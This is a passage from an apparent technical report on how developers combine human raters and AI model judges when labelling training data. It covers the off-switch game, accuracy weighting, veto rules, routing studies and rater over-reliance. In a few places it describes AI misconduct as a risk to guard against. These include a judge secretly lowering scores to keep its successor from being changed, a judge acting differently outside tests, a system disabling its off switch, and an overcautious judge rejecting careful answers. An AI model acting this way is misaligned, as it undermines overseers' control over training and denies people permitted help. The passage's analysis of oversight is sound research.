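| 95% | 10 | 10% | 9 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 100 | 10% | 4.5 | 8.05 |

When the harm from a bad output equals the benefit from a good one, the system should follow the rater only if the rater is less likely to be wrong than the model. In this simple case, the off-switch game leads to the same rule as the argument from accuracy. In the last row, the rater is wrong twice as often as the model, but following the rater is still much better, because the harm from a bad output is ten times the benefit from a good one and the rater catches most of the bad outputs. This is a reason to let a less accurate judge block dangerous outputs.

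Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a more forgiving kind of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then:

gain from waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, averaged over the robot's estimate. C is the chance that the person will overrule the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain (larger σ²) and when the person responds more to the action's real value (larger S). A rater who clicks at random has an S of 0, so the system never gains by asking. The assumption that errors are rare when stakes are high is generous to raters, because professional screeners often miss rare but dangerous targets.

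If the robot is certain of the action's value, it has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. Sometimes this is right, as in the researchers' example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. But a robot that is certain and wrong will be just as unwilling to defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is little use. In the original paper's simulations, making the robot less certain than the evidence warranted reduced its value to the person, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

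In a self-curating system, a model judge's confidence has to match its accuracy before that confidence can help decide who wins. The game also leaves out other sources of information about U, which real systems often have, such as web searches and software tests. With such a source, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

### When inferring preferences beats obeying

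The off-switch game has a single decision, but over many decisions a system can learn what a person wants and start to recognise which of their choices are mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that follows every order with one that estimates the person's preferences from all their orders so far and takes the action that best fits the estimate.

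If a rater chooses the more concise answer in 40 of 42 pairs, a system that always defers to the rater trains on all 42 choices as given. A system that infers preferences may infer that the rater prefers concise answers, treat the other two choices as mistakes, and reverse those labels.

Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot has a correct model of the person and infers what they want as well as possible from their orders, it does at least as well on average in every round as a robot that always obeys. The two do equally well only if they always act alike, which happens if the person never makes mistakes. In simulations where the robot chose among ten actions described by ten features, the inferring robot disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. Its advantage over the obedient robot was eventually larger with people who made more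 mistakes, but it learned more slowly from them because their orders were less informative.

These results depend on the robot's model of the person. Suppose the rater rejected the concise answer in those two pairs because it recommended a particular brand, and the system has no way to represent a dislike of product placement. The system will treat those choices as mistakes and overrule the rater, who had noticed something it missed. In the simulations, a robot that lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient, probably because the robot could explain more orders as deliberate, and the robot still did better than one that obeyed blindly.

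The researchers also tested a safeguard. The robot obeys the first ten orders whatever it infers, and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to the ordered action. If the robot has a complete set of features, the estimate should nearly always lead to that action. If it often doesn't, the robot is probably missing something the person cares about, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

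Modern reward models can fit almost any single choice, so a developer can't simply copy this check. A developer can adapt the idea by keeping the human choice in every conflict at first, then having raters judge the contested pairs again to find out how many of the choices the system would have overruled were slips.

Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience while their models of people are unreliable. The case for acting on inferred preferences instead of obeying is weaker still for a model judge that favours its own writing, because the robots in both papers aimed only to serve the person.

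### Weighing judges by their accuracy

When a question has a right answer, a developer can calculate how much each judge's vote should count. Suppose a model that is right 85% of the time prefers answer A, and a rater who is right 75% of the time prefers answer B. Assume also that both answers were equally likely to be better before the votes, and that the judges make their mistakes independently.

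If A is better, the model is right and the rater is wrong, which has a probability of 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125. If B is better, the model is wrong and the rater is right, which has a probability of 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. The odds in favour of A are therefore 0.2125 to 0.1125, or about 1.9 to 1, so the model is 65% likely to be right.

Each judge multiplies the odds for its preferred answer by p/(1 − p), where p is the judge's accuracy. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote has a weight:

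weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The side with the larger total wins. If its lead is D, its chance of being right is 1/(1 + e^−D), the same formula that a reward model uses to turn a difference in scores into a probability. A judge who is right half the time has a weight of 0. The model in the example has a weight of 1.73 and the rater 1.10, and the result changes if more raters join or the model becomes less accurate:

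| Model's accuracy | Model's weight | Raters who disagree with it | Raters' total weight | Winner | Winner's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.73 | 1 | 1.10 | Model | 65% |
| 85% | 1.73 | 2 | 2.20 | Raters | 61% |
| 85% | 1.73 | 3 | 3.30 | Raters | 83% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1 | 1.10 | Rater | 56% |

The last row could describe the same model when it judges its own outputs. If self-preference lowers its accuracy from 85% to 70%, it should lose to a single rater whom it would otherwise outvote. A developer who measured the model's accuracy only on other models' answers would give its judgments twice the weight they should have in a self-curating system.

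Accuracy also varies with the difficulty of the item. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, weights based on overall accuracy would be 1.96 for the model and 1.42 for the human majority, so the model would win every conflict. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The weights for those sentences are 0.43 and 0.91, so the human majority should win. This reversal is why developers experiment with routing, which means choosing a judge for each item.

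When deciding whether to accept an output, the developer also has to include how common good outputs are. If 95% are acceptable, the sum starts at ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in favour of acceptance. When the rater accepts an output and the model rejects it, the total is 2.94 + 1.10 − 1.73 = 2.31, or a 91% chance that the output is acceptable. The sum still favours acceptance, but the output is almost twice as likely to be bad as an average one. For something like medical advice, a 9% chance of a bad output may be too high.

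The calculation requires a right answer to measure p against. If the question is which answer the rater prefers, the rater is wrong only when they make a slip. A rater who slips 5% of the time has a weight of 2.94 and easily outvotes a model that predicts the rater's taste with 85% accuracy. If the question is which answer most beginners would prefer, the same rater is only guessing about other people and might deserve less weight than the model. Much of the dispute over whether to follow people or the more accurate judge is about which of these questions the label is supposed to answer.

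### Shared errors

Adding the weights is valid only if the judges' errors are independent. Three raters who are each right 75% of the time have a combined weight of 3.30, enough to outvote the model's 1.73. But if a fifth of items contain a convincing mistake that fools every rater, each rater must be right on about 94% of the remaining items to be right 75% of the time overall. All three are then right on 66% of items and all wrong on 20%. Their unanimous verdict is right 77% of the time, barely more often than one rater alone, so its true weight is 1.19. The model's verdict should win if the same mistakes don't fool it.

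The rater and the model can share errors too. If a model is right 85% of the time, a rater is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will be right on 94% of the items where they agree. If the rater is also wrong whenever the model is, that figure falls to 83%, and the model will always be right where they disagree. A calculation that assumes independent errors would then underestimate how often the model is right in conflicts and make the developer too confident in agreement.

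Human raters and model judges are likely to share errors in self-curating systems, because preference training encourages convincing wrong answers that may fool a model judge as well as a tired rater. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. A test result or a search of repair records is therefore more useful than another opinion from a judge who has read only the answer.

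With enough reference answers, a developer does not need to assume independence. When three raters oppose the model, the developer can look at past items with the same pattern of votes and count how often the raters were right. A hundred such items would give that share to within about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to show which side to trust if one is right much more often, but not if the two are close.

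### Letting either judge block an output

A veto rule suits cases where one bad output does much more harm than a good one does good. The system keeps an output only if neither the person nor the model objects on safety grounds. If their errors are independent and each misses 20% of unsafe outputs, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. However, the rule also rejects more good outputs. If each wrongly rejects 10% of them, together they discard 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

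Whether the price is worth paying depends on how common unsafe outputs are. For 1,000 outputs:

| Unsafe outputs | Rule | Unsafe outputs kept | Good outputs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One judge | 2 | 99 |
| 10 | Either can block | 0.4 | 188 |
| 200 | One judge | 40 | 80 |
| 200 | Either can block | 8 | 152 |

The second judge rejects about 56 good outputs for each extra unsafe one it stops when 1% of outputs are unsafe, but just over two when 20% are. A developer might accept losing 56 good outputs to stop instructions that could injure someone, but not to stop a mildly rude reply, so the rule needs a narrow definition of safety.

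Shared errors also weaken the veto. If the model misses half of the unsafe outputs that the rater misses, 10% get through instead of 4%. If it misses all of them, adding the model blocks no more unsafe outputs but still discards good ones.

The discarded outputs are unlikely to be a random selection. An overcautious judge may reject most answers about medicines or self-defence, including the careful ones, leaving few good examples for training the next model. The developer can reduce this damage by sending outputs the judge objects to for review instead of discarding them. In the case with 10 unsafe outputs, reviewers would have about 198 blocked items to read, 188 of them good. The system should also leave blocked outputs out of preference pairs until someone has reviewed them, because using them as rejected answers would train the next model to avoid answers that may be good.

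Review also limits the model's veto power. A judge that could permanently block any output would have considerable control over what its successor learns, even if it never chose an output. A person should therefore be able to overturn the model's objection after looking at its reasons.

### What AI companies' policies say

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has included a section on human oversight since October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover and remain faithful to human intent and oversight.

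*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, states that OpenAI's revised Model Spec requires models to accept that their judgment may be wrong even when they are confident, and that it does not override the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing them. Models must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut them down, and must not hide relevant information or evade monitoring. A model that disagrees with a decision should raise its concerns through proper channels, if there are any. OpenAI gave this principle its highest level of priority, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. The previous version already barred models from aiming to escape shutdown, but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

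The principle also covers human control of future models, which matters here because a model judge's labels help shape its successor. A judge that secretly lowered the scores of certain outputs to stop people from changing the next version would violate the principle. Models should also treat the side effects of their actions as real even when they seem to be in a test, so that they behave the same way in testing and in use. The weights calculated above depend on this consistency, because a judge's measured accuracy is of little use if it judges differently outside the test.

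These are statements of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges that the models now in use do not fully reflect the Spec (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the oversight section but finds that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases, where a rater and a model are most likely to disagree. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's emphasis on rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

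OpenAI's oversight principle governs how a model treats the people in charge of it, so it does not require the human rating to win every conflict over a training label. The people in charge may decide that a model judge's verdict should count for more than a tired rater's on a question of fact. The model judge should report its verdict honestly, including when it disagrees. To keep control, people need to choose the rule, see which labels it has changed, and be able to reverse both the labels and the rule.

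## Combining the two judgments item by item

In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the model was more accurate than the human raters overall but less accurate on the sentences where it was least confident. Routing lets a developer use each judge where it does better, by picking one verdict for each item instead of adding the two together with the log-odds weights described earlier. The simplest router keeps the model's judgment when the model's confidence is above a set threshold and otherwise uses a person's rating.

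The gain over using the model alone is:

gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − model's accuracy on them)

Suppose a system sends 20% of items to people, who are right on 75% of them, and the model would have been right on 65%. Overall accuracy rises by 0.20 × 10 = 2 percentage points. Routing low-confidence items to people therefore raises accuracy only if people do better than the model on those items, though they can do worse than the model on average.

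### Measuring confidence and setting a threshold

A language model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a developer can ask the same question many times and measure how often the most common answer appears. Jain and colleagues did this with their fact-checking model, a version of Gemini trained to search the web, quote evidence and judge whether a sentence is accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33. If 30 of 33 verdicts are "accurate", the final verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 30/33, or 91%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the confidence can't fall below 50%.

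Alternatively, the model can state its confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, answer each question 20 times and state its confidence each time. They took the most common answer and averaged the confidence of the responses that gave it. This predicted accuracy somewhat better than the share of responses that gave that answer, but the raw confidence figures still differed from actual accuracy by 18 percentage points on average.

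Calibration reduces such errors. The developer uses items with reference answers to measure how often the model is right at each level of confidence. If answers with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, the developer changes 90% to 70%. Xu and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces the raw confidence with values that rise in steps and never fall as the raw confidence rises. This cut the average error to 8 points. Another method, Platt scaling, fits a smooth S-shaped curve, much as Epping and colleagues did with human estimates. Both methods normally keep the answers in the same order of confidence.

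To set the threshold, the developer tries many values on items with reference answers and keeps the one that gives the highest combined accuracy. That value does best partly by luck, so the developer should test it on different items. Xu and colleagues used 40% of their items for calibration and setting thresholds, and the other 60% for testing. Jain and colleagues chose their threshold on the same sentences they used to score it, so their result is probably a little optimistic.

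### Routing in fact-checking

Jain and colleagues got the best results from routing when people judged the 280 sentences, 15% of the total, on which the model's confidence was 62% or lower. The human majority was right on 71.3% of these, 10.8 points more than the model, so routing raised overall accuracy by 0.15 × 10.8 = 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain was statistically significant. It also did not depend on the exact threshold of 62%, since routing beat the model alone at a range of other thresholds below 74%.

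The researchers then showed raters the model's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict. With this help, the human majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the combined system reached 91.3%. The assisted ratings came from a later round that was open to people who had already taken part, so some of the extra 2 points may come from practice rather than the help.

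A confidence threshold also saves labour, because people have to rate only 15% of the sentences. Some other routers compare the model's confidence with the rater's and use the answer with the higher confidence. These can improve accuracy, but they don't reduce the amount of rating because they need a human rating for every item.

This success is unusual. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), experiments typically fail to find that people and AI together do better than either alone. Jain later led two projects that tried routing on a wider range of tasks, and both gained much less from it.

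### Routing on other tasks

Xu and colleagues took 1,886 questions from nine existing sources. Some tested scientific knowledge, reasoning or the reading of long documents, some required a web search, and some asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The researchers left one source out of the routing tests because the model was already right on 98.3% of its questions. About 420 people answered the questions without the model's help.

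On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best router reached 69.3%, a gain of four questions over the model alone. Three of these were from the web-search set and one was from a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers estimated that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

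*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three studies. It covers 3,957 items from eight datasets, on tasks such as spotting deceptive messages, deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and checking claims about different cultures. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and took the most common answer among three raters as the human verdict. They compared this verdict with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer versions have since replaced.

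Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a measure of confidence, a calibration method, and a pairing of a model with assisted or unassisted raters. For each, they reported the routing rule that did best on the test items, which makes routing look slightly better than it would in practice. Even so, these rules were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the model or the raters alone, whichever was better on that dataset.

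The average includes some successes. One simple rule used the three raters' answer when they agreed with one another more than Sonnet's five attempts did. Over all 3,163 test items, it raised accuracy from 67.0% for Sonnet alone to 67.9%. On questions that required a web search, Sonnet was right on 81.2% and people on 80.4%, while the best routing rule reached 86.2%. On a set of reasoning problems, however, all three routing rules did worse than Sonnet alone. Fact-finding is thus the only kind of task on which routing helped in all three studies, although the gain in Xu and colleagues' study was only three more correct answers.

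### Who is right on each item

To see how much routing could gain, Shi and colleagues counted how often each judge was right. These are the results for Sonnet and unassisted raters on all 3,957 items:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The model is right on 49.8 + 15.5 = 65.3% of items and people are right on 49.8 + 12.7 = 62.5%. At least one of them is right on 78.0%, which is the accuracy of a perfect router. Both are wrong on the remaining 22.0%, so no router can get those items right. Some of these items are contested, because the model and people can give different wrong answers when a question has more than two options.

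The router's choice matters only on the 28.2% of items where exactly one judge is right. A system that always uses the model already gets 15.5 / 28.2 = 55% of these right. A router has to choose correctly on more than 55% of them to improve on the model, so one that tosses a coin does worse than no router at all:

| Correct choices where exactly one judge is right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 63.9% |
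| 55% | 65.3% (same as the model alone) |
| 60% | 66.7% |
| 70% | 69.5% |
| 100% | 78.0% |

A router has to be more accurate to beat the model when the model has a larger lead over the people. In Xu and colleagues' data, only the people were right on 8.9% of items. Together with the two overall accuracies, this implies that only the model was right on about 28%. To beat the model, a router would therefore have to choose correctly on more than about 76% of the items where only one side was right.

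The table also shows that people and models tend to fail on the same items. If Sonnet's errors and the raters' errors were independent, people would be right and Sonnet wrong on 0.625 × 0.347 = 21.7% of items, but the observed figure is 12.7%. Two models share even more of their errors. On the test items, a perfect router between Sonnet and Gemini would reach 74.9% accuracy, while a perfect router between people and either model would reach 78% or 79%. People were less accurate overall than Gemini but corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets. A developer who replaces the human raters with a second model because it is more accurate could therefore lose useful corrections.

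### Confident errors

With a confidence threshold, human raters review only the items the model is uncertain about. If the model is confident but wrong, nobody checks the item, even if any rater would have spotted the mistake.

Calibration doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model judges 100 transcripts of AI agents at work, gets 60 right and assigns 95% confidence to every verdict. Calibration lowers the confidence to 60% on all 100. That matches the model's accuracy, but the confidence is still the same for right and wrong verdicts, so any threshold sends either all of the transcripts or none to people.

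AUROC is the usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating or calibrating GPT-5-mini's confidence. The best reached 0.81 on a mixture of tasks, but on the deception tasks every method scored about 0.5. One of those tasks was to judge whether an agent was secretly doing something harmful alongside its assigned work. The model was wrong on about 40% of these transcripts, and its confidence stayed high.

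Sampling the model repeatedly can fail for the same reason, because a model that misreads a situation may misread it every time. In Shi and colleagues' robot task, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts on 39 unsafe instructions that people had correctly refused. The router used the model's answer in a tie, so even unanimous raters could not change the result. Across the robot task and the two deception tasks, the agreement-based router and two routers based on the content of the question all missed the same 59% of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, they had only 3% or 4% of missed corrections in common.

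Even when low confidence correctly identifies a hard item, people may find it harder still. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers matched. On the cultural questions, only people were right 33 times and only Sonnet was right 17 times. On the reasoning problems, the counts were 11 for people and 17 for Sonnet. A router needs to predict the difference between the two judges' accuracy, but the model's confidence is evidence only about the model's accuracy.

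Agreement among raters is not a reliable guide to which answer is correct. In one set of logic puzzles, two of the three raters often answered "unknown" to every part, and the router chose their wrong answer over a correct but less consistent one from the model. Across all the tasks, Shi and colleagues found that agreement among raters had an AUROC of only 0.64, compared with 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence.

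Using a single calibration for several tasks can also hide errors. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, calibration brought confidence much closer to accuracy over the whole collection, but the two still differed by 14 to 18 points on individual datasets. Overconfidence on one task had cancelled out underconfidence on another in the combined figure. A developer who checks only that figure might therefore choose a threshold that suits none of the tasks.

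Shi and colleagues tried several other ways to decide which answer to use. In one, they trained a small addition to an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read the model's reasoning and predict whether the answer was right. On safety tasks from the earlier study, its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for repeated sampling, and much of its advantage came from cases where the model repeated the same mistake. But it did not consistently improve routing. On the robot task, the resulting router almost always chose the human answer (96% of the time).

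In another, a model read only the question and followed written rules about which kinds of question people answer better. The rules came from patterns Xu and colleagues had noticed, such as people being good at recognising emotional manipulation. On average, this router was about 1 point less accurate than the model alone. It gained about 5 points on one deception task but lost about 7 on the cultural questions, so rules learned from one set of tasks did not carry over reliably to another.

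Confident errors are a particular risk in a self-curating system. The earlier coding experiments suggest that if a model misunderstands a problem when writing an answer, it may misunderstand it again when judging that answer. None of the three routing studies had a model judge its own outputs, though Jain and colleagues came close by using one version of Gemini to check answers from Gemini's chatbot.

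### Why the three studies differ

These are the results for unassisted raters, using the agreement-based rule for Shi and colleagues:

| Study | Items scored | Model alone | People alone | Routed | Where the model was least confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | People 71.3%, model 60.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | 952 | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | People 35.2%, model 37.7% |
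| Shi and colleagues (Sonnet) | 3,163 | 67.0% | 64.6% | 67.9% | Depended on the dataset |

The last column explains most of the difference between the first two studies. Jain and colleagues' raters could look up the facts themselves, so their accuracy fell only moderately on sentences that were difficult for the model. Many of Xu and colleagues' questions required specialist knowledge or long chains of reasoning. Non-specialists did slightly worse than GPT-5-mini on the questions where it was least confident, so sending all of those questions to them would have lowered accuracy. Specialist raters might have produced a different result.

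Shi and colleagues' raters were nearly as accurate as Sonnet and were right on many of the items it got wrong, but those items were hard to find. The researchers fitted one threshold or formula per pairing to several unrelated tasks, then applied it to all eight datasets, including two that were not used in the fitting. Jain and colleagues had a single task with two possible verdicts, a model trained for that task, and ten times as many attempts to estimate confidence from.

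The results also depend on which items were chosen. Jain and colleagues sampled sentences from real chatbot answers, most of which the model judged accurately and with high confidence. That left a small, identifiable group of hard cases. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, and rejected datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more. Their results are therefore a better guide to difficult oversight tasks than to ordinary labelling. A developer whose items resemble neither collection would need to fill in the four-way table for a sample of their own items before deciding whether a router is worth building.

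### Showing raters the model's answer

If a router cannot find the items that people would correct, a developer might instead show raters the model's answer and let them decide when to trust it. Raters may then over-rely on the model and accept wrong answers they would have rejected on their own. One cause is anchoring, the tendency of people's judgment to stay close to a plausible answer they have already seen.

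Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions with separate groups of raters, one unassisted and nine with different kinds of help. The table shows three of them, with the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What raters saw | Model right | Model wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
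| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts did best when the model was right and much worse when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Showing raters only the evidence was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the model was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a search can turn up useful passages even if the model draws the wrong conclusion from them.

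Two other approaches helped little. In a "debate" condition, raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. They did not over-rely on either, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, possibly because they had twice as much text to read. In a separate test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Raters who saw the model's verdicts still followed incorrect ones.

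Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern. In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. On items that Sonnet had got wrong, raters were right 36.7% of the time without this help and 20.6% with it. On items that Sonnet had got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the help. Overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the loss of nearly half of the human corrections.

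The loss lowers the highest accuracy any router could achieve. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so the share on which only people were right fell from 12.7% to 0.347 × 20.6% = 7.1%. A perfect router's accuracy would therefore fall from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

Offering several answers did not prevent over-reliance. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one deception task. They did not know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so its reasons for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive. In one example, a trading agent sent its manager a message saying that insider tips had played a part in a decision. All three unassisted raters correctly judged the message not deceptive, while all three who saw Sonnet's suggestions judged it deceptive, with less confidence on average.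 The model's own confidence was low enough for a router to send the item to people, so the system would have been right only if the raters were unassisted.

In another condition, Gemini divided each task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters' accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to raters, but Gemini filled in 96% of the answers on the cultural questions, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

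These comparisons do not show how much of the fall in accuracy the assistance caused. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and had no record of random assignment. The assistants also worked without web search, although the models used for comparison had it on two of the datasets. On the web-search questions, accuracy fell by 26 points among raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions. Some of the fall may therefore have come from suggestions worse than the answers a developer would normally show.

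Showing raters the model's answers does not always make them correct fewer of its errors, either. Xu and colleagues gave raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on 122 low-confidence questions. Individual accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Without help, the raters had been right on only 28.4% of these questions, so there were few correct judgments that the model's answers could have changed. The assistance improved the raters' answers, but the routed system's accuracy was 69.3% with or without it.

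### Labels that move towards the model's

Many labelling tasks have no single correct answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied how suggestions affect such tasks in an experiment with 410 annotators. They registered their hypotheses in advance. In the main part, people read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic and marked which of 20 themes appeared in each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

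Without suggestions, the human majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned. When other annotators saw GPT-4's themes before choosing, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. All five annotators endorsed 8% of GPT-4's themes in the unassisted group and 38% in the group whose interface had already highlighted them. Annotators followed the suggestions even when told that they came from AI.

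The suggestions changed the labels. Raters identified 4 excerpts in which people based a decision about vaccination on data when they worked unassisted, and 19 when they worked with one form of suggestion. A researcher using the second set of labels might conclude that data had been a major influence on this community, mostly because GPT-4 applied the theme more freely than people did.

Showing people the model's suggestions also made the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against each set of labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right themes and penalises adding wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who used the second set as reference answers would greatly overestimate how closely the model matches independent human judgment.

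Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 without suggestions, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They were no more likely to fail the questions that checked their understanding of the task. The experiment shows that human review left the labels much closer to the model's than independent human labels would have been, but it cannot show that the assisted labels were worse, because the themes are subjective.

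### The effect of practice

The best division of work can change as raters gain experience. Jain and colleagues later repeated the fact-checking task with the same pool of raters, who had by then done much more of this work. Unassisted individual accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Some raters may have seen the same sentences before, so part of the improvement could be specific to this dataset.

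Routing still helped with the practised raters, raising accuracy from 87.7% for the model alone to 90.3% for the combined system. Showing these raters evidence no longer made a significant difference (90.5%). Showing them the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The combined system then reached 88.9%, below the 90.3% it reached when they had no help.

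Help that is useful to a beginner can therefore mislead the same person later. A developer who tests an interface on new raters and keeps it for a year may end up with assistance that makes the labels worse. The simplest safeguard is to keep some raters unassisted and compare the groups regularly. The threshold may also need adjusting, since raters can usefully judge more items as they improve, but fewer as the model improves. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment, however, the best threshold hardly changed.

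### Collecting the human rating first

Systems should therefore record a person's rating before showing them the model's verdict. None of the experiments above directly compared this order with the reverse. Shi and colleagues propose testing it, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring an initial decision before showing AI advice reduced over-reliance. The stronger support is indirect. Verdicts shown in advance pulled raters towards the model's errors in fact-checking, and suggestions pulled annotators towards the model's labels in subjective work.

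The rule also preserves the rater's independent judgment, regardless of how people respond to advice. Once the system has saved the first rating, the developer can still show the model's answer, collect a second rating, and measure how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one. If the rater sees the advice first, the developer cannot recover the independent judgment.

One way to apply the rule is to have the rater and the model judge each item separately. If they agree, the system keeps the shared verdict. If they disagree, the rater sees the evidence the model used, without its reasoning or verdict, and rates the item again. The system stores both of the rater's ratings but uses only the first to measure agreement or evaluate the model. The developer should estimate how much to trust the second rating from rater accuracy measured under the same conditions, because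 assisted and unassisted raters make different mistakes.

When there are only two possible verdicts, this procedure can reveal the model's verdict to raters. If they get a second look only after a conflict, they will soon work out that a second look means the model disagreed with them. The developer can prevent this by also asking for a second look at a random selection of items on which the rater and the model agreed.

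## Training on items where the two disagree

When a rater and a model judge still disagree about an item after a second look, the developer has to decide how to train on it. Suppose the rater prefers answer A and the model prefers answer B. If the rater is right 75% of the time and the model 85%, as in the earlier example, B has about a 65% chance of being the better answer. The developer can drop the pair, give the rater's label less weight, combine both labels into a probability, send the pair for relabelling, or use the model's label.

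### What each choice does to the loss

A reward model learns by reducing its loss, a number that grows as its predictions move away from the labels. For one pair:

loss = −w × [q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the reward model's predicted probability that B is better, and w is the weight of the pair. The label q is 1 for B, 0 for A, or a number in between. Each training step changes B's score relative to A's in proportion to w × (q − p). If p starts at 50%, the choices compare as follows:

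| Choice | w | q | First push towards B | Where the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rater's label | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | Never: A's lead keeps growing |
| Keep the rater's label at half weight | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | Never: A's lead grows more slowly |
| Drop the pair | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Keep both labels as a probability | 1 | 0.65 | +0.15 | When B leads by about 0.6 |
| Let the model's label stand | 1 | 1 | +0.50 | Never: B's lead keeps growing |

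Relabelling replaces q with the new raters' verdict.

Halving the pair's weight only slows the reward model's movement toward the label. If the model trains on the pair often enough, and no similar pair counteracts it, the predicted probability that A is better will still approach 1. If the label is a probability, also called a soft label, the prediction moves toward that probability instead. A soft label of 0.65 for A has the same effect as including the pair twice, once with A preferred at a weight of 0.65 and once with B preferred at a weight of 0.35. The same is true for DPO, whose loss has the same form.

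Dropping contested pairs leaves only pairs whose labels match the model judge's, so the raters influence which pairs stay in the data but can never correct the model. Keeping the model's label on contested pairs also prevents raters from correcting it. A soft label is only as good as the accuracy estimates behind it, and on a factual question it gives a wrong answer partial credit that a quick check could have removed. Relabelling is the most expensive option, and it helps only if the new raters are more careful or better informed than the first.

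### Strong models trained on weaker labels

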